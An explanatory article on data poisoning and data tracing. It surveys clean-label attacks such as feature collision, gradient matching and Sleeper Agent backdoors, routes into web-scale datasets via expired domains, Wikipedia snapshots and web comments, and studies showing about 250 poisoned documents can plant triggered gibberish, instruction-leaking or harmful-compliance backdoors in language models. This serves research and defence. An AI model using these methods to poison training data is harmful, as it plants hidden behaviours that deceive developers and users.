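# Data poisoning, data tracing and the cleaning of training data before a model is trained

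## How can training data give a model a hidden property?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it acquires a behaviour its maker did not intend. In data tracing, the owner of some images or texts makes the same kind of alteration before publishing them, so that she can later show that somebody trained a model on them. In both cases, the supplier of the data plants a hidden property, which is a feature of the finished model that its trainer does not know about. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classes poisoning as an attack on the training stage, unlike attacks that feed misleading inputs to a finished model without changing it. Researchers have run most of their experiments on images, but text is also a concern because the developers of language models gather more of it from the web than anyone could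 read.

### What a model takes from its examples

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Write it F(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the parameters together. If the model is a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, its output is a list of probabilities, one for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Every training example pairs an input with a label, the answer the trainer wants: a photograph, say, and the words "stop sign". A loss function ℓ turns the gap between prediction and label into a number. Training, as Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) set it out in *BadNets*, is a search for the parameters that make the total loss over all n examples as small as possible:

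θ* = the θ that minimises ℓ(F(x₁; θ), y₁) + ℓ(F(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + ℓ(F(xₙ; θ), yₙ)

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. The trainer usually starts from random parameters, takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. She then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times. Each example changes the parameters slightly each time it is used, regardless of where it came from, so whoever chooses the examples has some influence over those changes.

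The early layers of an image network respond to simple things such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes. The part of the network that turns an input into a list of numbers describing it is the feature extractor, and a small last part makes the decision from that list. Features learned for one task are often useful for another, so trainers commonly fine-tune a network that someone else has trained, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own. A hidden property can carry over with the features. Gu and colleagues planted one in a classifier of US traffic signs, kept its feature extractor, and retrained the rest on unaltered Swedish signs. The Swedish classifier scored 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the pattern used to plant the property. When the US network had no planted property, the same pattern lowered the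 Swedish classifier's score by only about 2.5 points.

Language models learn the same way. The input is a stretch of text and the label is the next word or word fragment, so the labels come from the text itself. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest phase, uses text mostly from the web. Fine-tuning follows, using smaller and more selected datasets. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a list of security risks for language models, says poisoned data can enter in both phases.

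### Three parties and one photograph

*Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) describes three parties in the supply of training data. The data contributor publishes data it holds. The data curator collects data from many contributors, prepares it, and labels it where needed. The model trainer trains a model on the result. One organisation may well be both curator and trainer.

A lawsuit over a photograph by Robert Kneschke shows the first half of this path in unusual detail. LAION, a German non-profit that builds datasets for AI research, downloaded the picture from the website of a stock photo agency whose terms prohibited automatic downloading. The picture went into a dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December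 2025, as Technology's Legal Edge reported in *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025), and the case is now before the Federal Court of Justice.

*LAION-5B* (2022) describes how such a picture gets into a dataset. The curator's software starts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and picks out images that have an alt-text, the short description a browser displays when a picture fails to load. It downloads each image and drops the pair if the text has fewer than 5 characters or the image is smaller than 5 KB. It also removes files that look malicious, oversized or redundant. Finally, it filters the remaining pairs by how well the picture and text match, as measured by a neural network called CLIP. When someone trains a model on the dataset, the photograph, along with billions of others, is used to adjust the model's parameters. If the photographer had changed the pixels slightly before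 uploading the picture, the curator would have had no original to compare it with.

Someone other than the original publisher can also gain control of an image. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites earlier work on datasets that list web addresses. An adversary could have bought expired domains and taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier collection of some 400 million pairs, or about 40,000 images. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted text from web pages into the crawl, through extraction and quality filtering, and into the trained model's conversations with users. Filtering is the uncertain step, since ordinary quality filters may happen to remove the planted text before training.

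The curator can act on manipulated data before it affects the model, either by discarding suspicious examples (filtering) or by altering them so that they stay useful but no longer carry a hidden property (purification). Some of the literature calls this "pre-training purification", but "before training" is safer wording because "pre-training" is easy to misread as the pretraining stage. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses "pretraining defenses" for methods that remove suspicious samples from a training set, as opposed to defences that work during or after training. In this sense, the term covers cleaning a small fine-tuning set just before fine-tuning as well as cleaning a web crawl before pretraining.

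### One definition for poisoning and tracing

Suppose the contributor has a secret s. It may be a particular image, a pattern or a random direction. She uses it to manipulate her part of a dataset D, which becomes D′. Training on D would have given the parameters θ, and training on D′ gives θ′. She also has a test T that uses the secret and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model has a hidden property if, with high probability,

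T(θ′, s) = 1 and T(θ, s) = 0,

while θ′ performs about as well as θ on ordinary inputs. The words "with high probability" are there because training involves chance: two runs on the same data start from different random numbers and end in different parameters.

Huang and colleagues describe hidden properties in words, and the formula condenses their description. Gu and colleagues had already given a formal definition for one case, where a model's buyer tests it on held-out examples. The manipulated model must reach the accuracy the buyer demands, and its prediction must differ from that of an honestly trained model on every input with the planted pattern. Without this comparison, the definition would also include ordinary mistakes, such as a classifier taking a certain wolf for a dog whatever data it learned from.

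Poisoning and tracing fit the same formula with different secrets and different tests. A poisoner's secret might be one image x′ and a wrong label y′, and his test succeeds if F(x′; θ′) yields y′. An owner's secret is her mark, a randomly drawn signal. In radioactive data, the tracing method that Huang and colleagues study, she uses a statistical test to check whether the model's parameters align with the mark more than chance would explain.

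The difference in purpose also changes which half of the definition matters. The poisoner wants T(θ′, s) = 1, and he doesn't care whether an honest model would have made the same error. But if an honest model passes the owner's test, she will accuse someone falsely. Her mark therefore has to be random, because otherwise she couldn't calculate how often a model that wasn't trained on her data would lean towards it by chance.

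### Kinds of manipulation

A clean-label manipulation alters only the inputs, so the poisoned examples still "appear to be labeled correctly according to an expert observer", in the words of Shafahi and colleagues, quoted in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). A dirty-label manipulation also changes labels. Huang and colleagues consider only clean-label manipulations because the curator often assigns the labels. One dataset may label a face with the person's name and another may label the same face "happy", and the contributor has no control over which label is used. NIST also regards the clean-label attacker as more realistic, though he typically needs more poisoned examples. The argument that the curator controls the labels is strong for images that people label by hand. It is weaker for pairs of image and alt-text, where whoever runs the web page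 supplies both, and plain text has no separate label.

Attacks also differ in how much of the model's behaviour they change. Untargeted poisoning, also called indiscriminate or availability poisoning, lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen input. Subpopulation attacks fall between these two and affect a whole group of inputs. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a sticker. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) points out that a backdoor requires the adversary to act twice, because he must also get the trigger into the input when the model is used. A targeted attack doesn't need this second step, but the adversary must know in advance which input he wants misclassified.

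General degradation hardly counts as hidden, because the model does worse on ordinary inputs and, as NIST notes, the trainer can see this in the usual performance figures. Targeted attacks and backdoors leave the model doing well on ordinary inputs, and they are the attacks that matter for cleaning data before training.

Early poisoning attacks aimed to degrade a model's performance. NIST dates the first known one to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues sent the filter SpamBayes emails that each contained an entire English dictionary. The victim correctly marked these as spam, so the filter learned to associate ordinary words with spam. It became useless with 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, though the messages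 were so long that they contained far more than 1% of the words. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. They used the gradient to find where a single mislabelled point would do the most harm. With 100 training images of handwritten digits, one such point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. *BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues, later described what NIST calls the first backdoor poisoning attack. They added pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square to the training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The resulting model classified more than 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the altered pictures. The attacker in *BadNets* is a dishonest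 trainer to whom a customer has outsourced the work. Later research studied attackers who contribute training data and control much less of the process.

### Bounds and measures

A contributor who wants to stay unnoticed limits how much she changes each image. A digital colour image stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Huang and colleagues use a bound of 16 out of 255 in their poisoning experiments, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. This bound is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255, where δ is the change to the image on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound doesn't limit how many values change, so all 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values may change in a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The result usually looks like the same picture with faint noise, which a careful viewer might spot on a clear sky. A yellow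 square added to a stop sign exceeds the bound even though it covers only a small area, because it changes some values there by more than 16.

Accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that a model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of target inputs, or of inputs with the trigger, on which the model shows the planted behaviour. For targeted attacks, this rate is based on few cases, because every target requires a new poisoned dataset and a newly trained model. Huang and colleagues ran 20 trials on CIFAR-10, altering 500 of the 50,000 training images in each. Without cleaning, the attack succeeded in 17 trials, and average accuracy was 92%. An attack with a true success rate of 14% after cleaning would still fail in all 20 trials about one time in twenty, so a result of 0 out of 20 would not prove that the cleaning had fully worked. A model can also give a target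 the adversary's label without having been poisoned. When the same researchers trained models on only a tenth of the clean images and none of the poisoned ones, accuracy fell to 56%, and one target in 20 still received the adversary's label, presumably because weak models make many errors.

Huang and colleagues measure how well a detector picks out data to trust by its precision and recall on clean examples, whereas most security work counts the attacks caught. Precision is the share of selected examples that are clean, and recall is the share of all clean examples that the detector selects. If 500 of 50,000 images are manipulated, random selection already achieves a precision of 0.99. A detector with a precision of 0.991 and a recall of 0.3 selects 14,850 clean images and about 135 manipulated ones. With a precision of 0.998 and a recall of 0.1, it selects 4,950 clean images and about ten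 manipulated ones.

Tracing uses the p-value, which is the probability that a model which never saw the marked data would lean towards the mark at least as strongly as the model under test. Huang and colleagues count a p-value below 0.05 as detection, so on average the test wrongly flags one in twenty models that never saw the marked data. When they trained 20 models on only clean images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the test reported marked data in one of them.

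## How does a poisoner plant a behaviour without changing any label?

In clean-label poisoning, each poisoned image still matches its label, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. An image labelled "frog" shows a frog, with some faint noise on it. But a network computes with the pixel values, and many small changes to them can add up to a large change in the result. Suppose the network begins with a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Random noise that moves each value up or down by 16/255 would typically change the sum by about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the sum changes by 3,072 × 0.01 × 16/255, or about 1.9. A viewer would see much the same faint noise in both cases.

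*SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images produced by 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisons that altered the picture but not the label. A poisoner can therefore make many changes that inspectors are likely to miss. The difficulty is finding changes that make a network he doesn't control misclassify a picture he hasn't altered.

### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, proposed a method called feature collision. The poisoner picks a target x′, say an airplane that he wants the model to call a frog, and a base image b, which is an ordinary frog. Write f(x) for the list of numbers that the feature extractor computes from x. He then looks for a poison p:

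p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is small when the poison p has nearly the same features as the airplane. The second term, weighted by β, is small when the pixels of p stay close to the frog's. People who look at p see a frog and label it as one.

A trainer then keeps the same feature extractor fixed and trains only the last part of the network on data that include p. To classify p as a frog, training has to move the boundary between the classes. The airplane has almost the same features as p, so it ends up on the frog side too. Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a classifier that told dogs from fish. Each attack added one poisoned image to the training set, and the attack succeeded for all 1,099 targets they tested. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%.

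The task partly explains the perfect score. The researchers point out that the last part of the network had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training images, so training could fit every image exactly, including the poison. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and a feature extractor known to the attacker, *SAGE* reports success in only 15–35% of trials. A later variant, Bullseye Polytope, surrounds the target's features with those of many poisons and succeeded in 95–100% of trials.

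If the trainer lets all the layers change, the collision tends to disappear during training. The poison had an airplane's features only because of flaws in the early layers. Training on it with the label "frog" corrects those flaws, so its features move back among the frogs' while the airplane's stay where they were. Shafahi and colleagues countered this by using 50 poisons, each made from a different base image with the target laid over it at 30% opacity. The attack then succeeded about 60% of the time on one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, though the overlay was hard to notice for some targets and easier for others. Their network had also started from pretrained weights.

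Poisoning a network trained from scratch, meaning from random parameters, is even harder, because the poisoner designed the collision using another network's features. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) used the feature-collision goal in their own attack and trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, from scratch on the poisoned data. The attack succeeded 1.25% of the time, compared with 90% for their own goal, gradient matching, under the same conditions.

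### A problem with another problem inside it

What the poisoner wants is a property of a model that nobody has trained yet. He controls P of the n training images and may add a perturbation δᵢ to each of them, within the bound ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε. For all other images, δᵢ is zero. His task is then:

choose δ to minimise ℓ(F(x′; θ(δ)), y′),

where θ(δ) = the θ that minimises ℓ(F(x₁ + δ₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(F(xₙ + δₙ; θ), yₙ)

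The upper line is the attacker's loss, which is low when the finished model gives the target x′ the label y′. The lower line is ordinary training on the poisoned data, carried out by someone other than the attacker. Researchers call this a bilevel problem. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), changing the upper line lets the same formulation describe attacks with other aims. For example, an attacker who wants general damage maximises the model's overall loss in that line.

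For a simple classifier, such as the one Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2012, the poisoner can calculate how the solution of the lower problem shifts when a data point moves. For a deep network, he would have to trace the influence of every pixel through the many thousands of updates in the training run. He also doesn't know the random numbers from which the run will start. *MetaPoison* (2020) quotes earlier researchers who concluded from their failures that neural networks were more resilient to poisoning than other learning algorithms.

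*MetaPoison* overturned that conclusion with an approximation. It simulates only a few training steps ahead, but on many partly trained networks. It was the first clean-label attack to work on networks trained from scratch. The attack required a lot of computation, which Geiping and colleagues put at nearly 8,900 passes through the training data for a single set of poisons.

### Gradient matching

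The easiest way to make a model classify a particular airplane image as a frog would be to add that image to the training set with the label "frog", so that each training step directly lowered the attacker's loss. A clean-label attacker can't mislabel the image, but he can try to make correctly labelled frog images move the model's parameters in the same direction as the mislabelled airplane would have.

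Let g′ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the parameters, and let g be the sum of the gradients that the poisoned images contribute to training. Geiping and colleagues choose the perturbations that minimise

B(δ, θ) = 1 − (g′ · g) / (‖g′‖ ‖g‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The objective compares only directions because the gradients' lengths vary greatly during training, and no fixed perturbation could match them throughout.

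In a model with only two parameters, g′ = (1, 0) would mean that the attacker's loss rises with the first parameter and doesn't depend on the second. A training step of size 0.1 subtracts 0.1 × g from the parameters, where g is the poisons' gradient. If g is (0, 1), the step changes only the second parameter, so the attacker's loss stays the same, and B = 1. If g is (0.8, 0.6), the step lowers the first parameter by 0.08 and the attacker's loss by about the same amount, and B = 0.2.

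The result is approximate because the gradient changes along the way. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, the loss in this example falls by at least 0.08 − 0.005L, so a very curved loss surface or a much larger step could cancel the decrease. Geiping and colleagues prove more generally that every step of ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss, as long as the steps are small enough relative to the alignment. They also prove that if some alignment persists to the end, training approaches a point where small steps can't lower that loss further.

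The method's weak spot is its assumption that the gradients stay aligned. The poisoner optimises B for a single set of parameters, taken from a network he has trained on clean data, whereas the trainer's network passes through thousands of other settings. No theorem guarantees that the alignment carries over, but Geiping and colleagues found that in a poisoned ResNet-18 the training gradient stayed positively aligned with the attacker's throughout. In a clean one the alignment turned negative after the first phase, so ordinary training was working against the attacker.

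This also helps explain how so few poisons can be enough. Suppose that, at some moment in training, the network already fits the clean images well, so their gradients average only −0.005 along the attacker's direction, while the poisons' gradients average 0.8. If 1% of the images are poisoned, the overall average is 0.99 × (−0.005) + 0.01 × 0.8, or about +0.003, so the poisons have reversed its sign.

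Gradient matching also takes little computation, since the poisoner needs only one trained network and his own images. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, in under four hours on one graphics processor. They estimate that *MetaPoison* would have taken more than 500 days. They altered 0.05% of the images by at most 8/255, and the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Many trainers randomly crop, shift and mirror images to get more variety from the same data, which can weaken the attack. On CIFAR-10 this cut the success of one set of poisons from 100% to 32.5%, but success rose to about 91% when the researchers accounted for these changes in computing the perturbations.

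### From one target to a trigger

A targeted attack spends all this effort on one picture. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, use gradient matching to plant a backdoor instead. They replace the loss on a single target with the average loss over many images of one class, each with a small colourful patch p added to it:

average of ℓ(F(x + p; θ), y′) over images x from the chosen class

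The poisons are again correctly labelled images with bounded perturbations. They imitate the gradient that patched, mislabelled images would have produced, but none of them contains the patch, which first appears when the adversary uses it on the finished model. In *BadNets*, by contrast, the yellow square was visible in the training data.

With 1% of CIFAR-10's training images poisoned and the changes to them bounded at 16/255, networks gave patched images the adversary's label 85% of the time. Two older clean-label backdoors each worked about 4% of the time when Souri and colleagues trained networks from scratch on them. The rate was 34% with gradient matching alone, without choosing the images that most influenced training or updating the attacker's own network while making the poisons.

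The perturbations have to be fairly large. At 8/255 the success rate dropped to 37%. Souri and colleagues cite work in which human inspection detected poisoned samples effectively, whereas annotators missed 86% in the study that *SAGE* cites. Visibility probably varies a good deal between attacks. Results also differ widely between pairs of classes, with some backdoors working on almost every patched image and others on few.

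### How often it works on untreated data

Huang and colleagues repeated both attacks to produce poisoned data for cleaning. They used CIFAR-10 and 50 classes of TinyImageNet, which has somewhat larger images, and built 20 poisoned datasets for each attack on each collection. In each dataset, they poisoned 1% of the training images, all from the class whose label the adversary wanted, with a perturbation bound of 16/255.

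| | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack: successful trials | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Backdoor: triggered inputs given the adversary's label | 89.47% | 81.09% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images, targeted attack | 91.97% | 61.32% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images, backdoor | 91.93% | 61.08% |

The attacks therefore work for people who didn't invent them, and the accuracy figures would give a trainer no reason for suspicion. The success rates for targeted attacks are rough, since 17 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The 1% also makes the attack look a little easier than it is, because the attacker has to supply a large share of one class. On CIFAR-10 it comes to 500 images, which is a tenth of the target class, and on TinyImageNet it is 250 images, or half of the class.

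*SAGE* reports newer figures for gradient matching on CIFAR-10, again with 500 poisons and 20 trials. The attack succeeded in 75% of trials at a bound of 8/255, 95% at 16/255 and 100% at 22/255. Geiping and colleagues had reported 45% over 100 trials with the same share of poisons and a bound of 8/255. The success rate of gradient matching therefore depends on the details of how the victim trains.

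### What the poisoner has to know

Early clean-label attacks assumed complete knowledge of the victim's model. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tried to make poisons that work on unknown networks, but in a later benchmark with training from scratch, those poisons succeeded in at most 1% of trials. In the *SAGE* tests of feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, the attacker has the exact feature extractor that the trainer will reuse. This is plausible because many trainers start from the same few public networks. Neither method strictly requires the exact extractor, and Bullseye Polytope transfers to other networks more reliably than feature collision.

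Geiping and colleagues assume that an attacker using gradient matching knows the victim model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) but not its starting parameters. He doesn't need access to the images he leaves unaltered. He does have to predict the labels, even though he doesn't change them, because the gradient of a poisoned image depends on its label. If the curator chooses a different kind of label than the attacker expected, the attacker has matched the wrong gradient.

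Testing poisons on kinds of network other than the one they were made on shows how much the architecture matters. The bound was 8/255 for the targeted attack and 16/255 for the backdoor, so the two halves of the table are not comparable.

| Poisons made on | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack, Geiping and colleagues | | | |
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Two networks of each kind | 49% | 38% | 35% |
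| Backdoor, Souri and colleagues | | | |
| One ResNet-18 | not tested | 29% | 32% |
| Several networks, none of the victim's kind | 63% | 42% | 55% |
| Several networks, including the victim's kind | 68% | 67% | 85% |

Poisons made using a single network are much less effective against an unfamiliar one, but making them using several networks at once recovers part of the loss. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can therefore partly compensate by using more computation. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models without revealing how. The attacker's label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five in all of them. The test used only one target picture and a generous bound of 32/255, so it shows that the attack can work on a commercial system but gives little indication of how often it would.

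*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the requirements for a backdoor by deriving a faint trigger mathematically, without the adversary needing a model of their own or any access to the training data. The adversary adds the trigger to a few correctly labelled images of the target class. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images out of 50,000, with a perturbation bound of 10/255, gave an attack success rate of 95.72%, and a single image gave 74%. Models trained without the poisoned images assigned the adversary's label to at most about 5% of inputs with the trigger, so the behaviour comes from the poisoning.

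Under the same conditions, Sleeper Agent reached 0.70%. These conditions were harder than those in its original tests, where it reached only 25% with 50 images and a looser bound, but the comparison still shows that far less poison is now needed. The newer attack's trigger also worked on several architectures without adjustment, though less well on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which were used here to classify images. With 20 poisoned images, the success rate was 50% on one transformer and 36% on another. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the attack needed 520 poisoned images, 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class, to reach 84%.

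*Checkerboard* is less well hidden than gradient matching because its trigger appears in the poisoned training images. Like any backdoor, it also requires the adversary to alter the image he wants misclassified. An adversary who can't do that still needs a targeted attack. These results are all for image classifiers. In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) doubt that poisoners can easily reach the training data of language models, or that a planted behaviour would survive the later stages of training.

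## How much poisoned text does it take to compromise a language model?

He and colleagues raised doubts about access to the training data and about whether a planted behaviour lasts. Both doubts depend on how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Developers train language models on hundreds of billions or even trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If an attacker must poison a fixed share of those tokens, he needs more poisoned text as training sets grow. If a fixed number of documents is enough, he needs no more for a larger training set, which also gives him more places to put them.

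### Ways into the data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that taking control of 0.01% of LAION-400M by buying expired domains would have cost no more than $60 a year. Each user of the dataset downloads the images from the web, so a domain's new owner can serve different ones. Older datasets are easier to tamper with because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are exposed too. On the day COYO-700M, another image dataset, was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy.

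The researchers bought a few such domains, returned only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test whether such small shares matter, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-text model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Wikipedia, a common source of training text, has a different weakness. It forbids crawlers to copy its live pages and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. The software that makes each snapshot copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before the software reaches it. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but the edit would stay in that snapshot.

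Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already exploited expired domains in this way and found none. They warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied, and six adopted integrity checks, which let users detect whether content has changed since the dataset's makers collected it.

### A fixed share of the corpus

Early studies of poisoned pretraining measured the poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They argued that an attacker could reach this share through Wikipedia alone. Carlini and colleagues estimated that timed edits could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of an open training set, so an attacker could alter about 0.27% of the set. This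 estimate depends heavily on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, a newer open corpus, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents, though its share of tokens may differ.

Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours, each in separate models. Three were backdoors triggered by a particular string in the prompt. One was meant to make the model produce gibberish, another to make it repeat its instructions, which may be confidential, and the third to make it comply with a harmful request. The fourth behaviour was a preference for one product over another, or for a false claim over a true one. It had no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots in the usual way, by fine-tuning them on unpoisoned examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers.

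Three of the four behaviours outlasted this fine-tuning. Some models still answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish. Given a hand-written extraction prompt, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters repeated more of their instructions than clean models did. The planted preferences were also still measurable. The fourth behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, did not persist. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, but their answers often became incoherent, so the trigger still had some effect.

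The researchers counted a behaviour as persistent if it had any measurable effect, which is a low bar for the preferences but not for the gibberish. The gibberish still persisted when they lowered the poisoning rate to 0.001%, or one million tokens. Because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the experiment couldn't show whether persistence depends on the share of poisoned text or the absolute amount. The difference matters a lot in practice, because an attacker who had to poison 0.1% of a trillion tokens would need a billion poisoned tokens.

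### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by adding clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents the same. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the most efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

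The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. To measure it, the researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first token, p₂ the probability it gives to the second token after seeing the first, and so on for N tokens, then

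perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

A perplexity of 50 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores low and random tokens score very high. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 in every model by the end of training, so the exact threshold makes little difference here.

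The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. In the largest training set, that is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

Poisoned text made up 0.0035% of the standard amount of training data for the 600-million-parameter model, about 20 times its share of the largest training set, but the attack worked about equally well on both models. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest set would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the attack.

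The title's "near-constant" is a fair description. At every model size, the minimum number of poisoned documents was between 100 and 250, so it could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 without the results showing it, while the training data grew more than fortyfold.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution by clean text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the attack worked about equally well on models of the same size trained on four times as much clean text. Another probable reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on more of it does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger.

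### Other behaviours and further training

A model that produces gibberish has broken down, so Souly and colleagues also tested a more specific behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. Starting from a checkpoint halfway through the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, they continued training on mixtures in which 0.1% to 5% of the examples were poisoned. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, and little on their share of the data. The models kept to English after strings that only resembled the trigger. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

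The researchers then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate slowly declined from near 100%. The speed of the decline varied with how the poison had been mixed in, but three mixtures were too few to explain why. The decline matters for interpreting the main experiment, because the behaviour had little time to fade there. The poisoned documents were scattered randomly over the whole of training, so with 250 of them, the last one comes on average when only 0.4% of the training remains.

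Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger followed them. They varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples still largely determined how well the attack worked. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. Zhang and colleagues had planted this behaviour during pretraining, but it did not survive in their models. To plant it during fine-tuning, however, an attacker has to insert examples into data that developers usually select themselves. Souly and colleagues mention outside contractors as one possible route, but add that its feasibility is less well studied.

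### Larger models, real websites and harder behaviours

The figure of 250 documents comes from pretraining experiments with a limited scope. The researchers planted simple behaviours in models of at most 13 billion parameters, and they put the documents into the training set themselves. They didn't check whether the behaviours would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French-English models, provides evidence from a larger model. Its developers planted triggers that switch the language from English to French or German. The triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and more than 98% of the time in those with 8 and 24 billion. But the developers used 25,600 poisoned samples per trigger, about a hundred times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, so the result doesn't show whether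 250 would be enough at 24 billion parameters.

Whether the documents would reach the training set at all is the subject of *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The study estimates how much text an attacker could plant through comments on other people's websites. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. The researchers substituted their own text for existing comments in stored copies of such pages, and 71.9% of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Of the pages that were left, 5.5% passed the language and quality filters. The chance of success for a randomly chosen page is the product of the three:

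0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set, and the study gives a range of 100,000 to a million. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post closer to 6,500 comments. Automated software could do that, but the estimate is based on a single set of filters and ignores any spam protection on the websites. It also combines two studies that used different kinds of text. The simulated comments were readable questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents were far longer and consisted largely of random tokens, so a quality filter would probably reject them more often.

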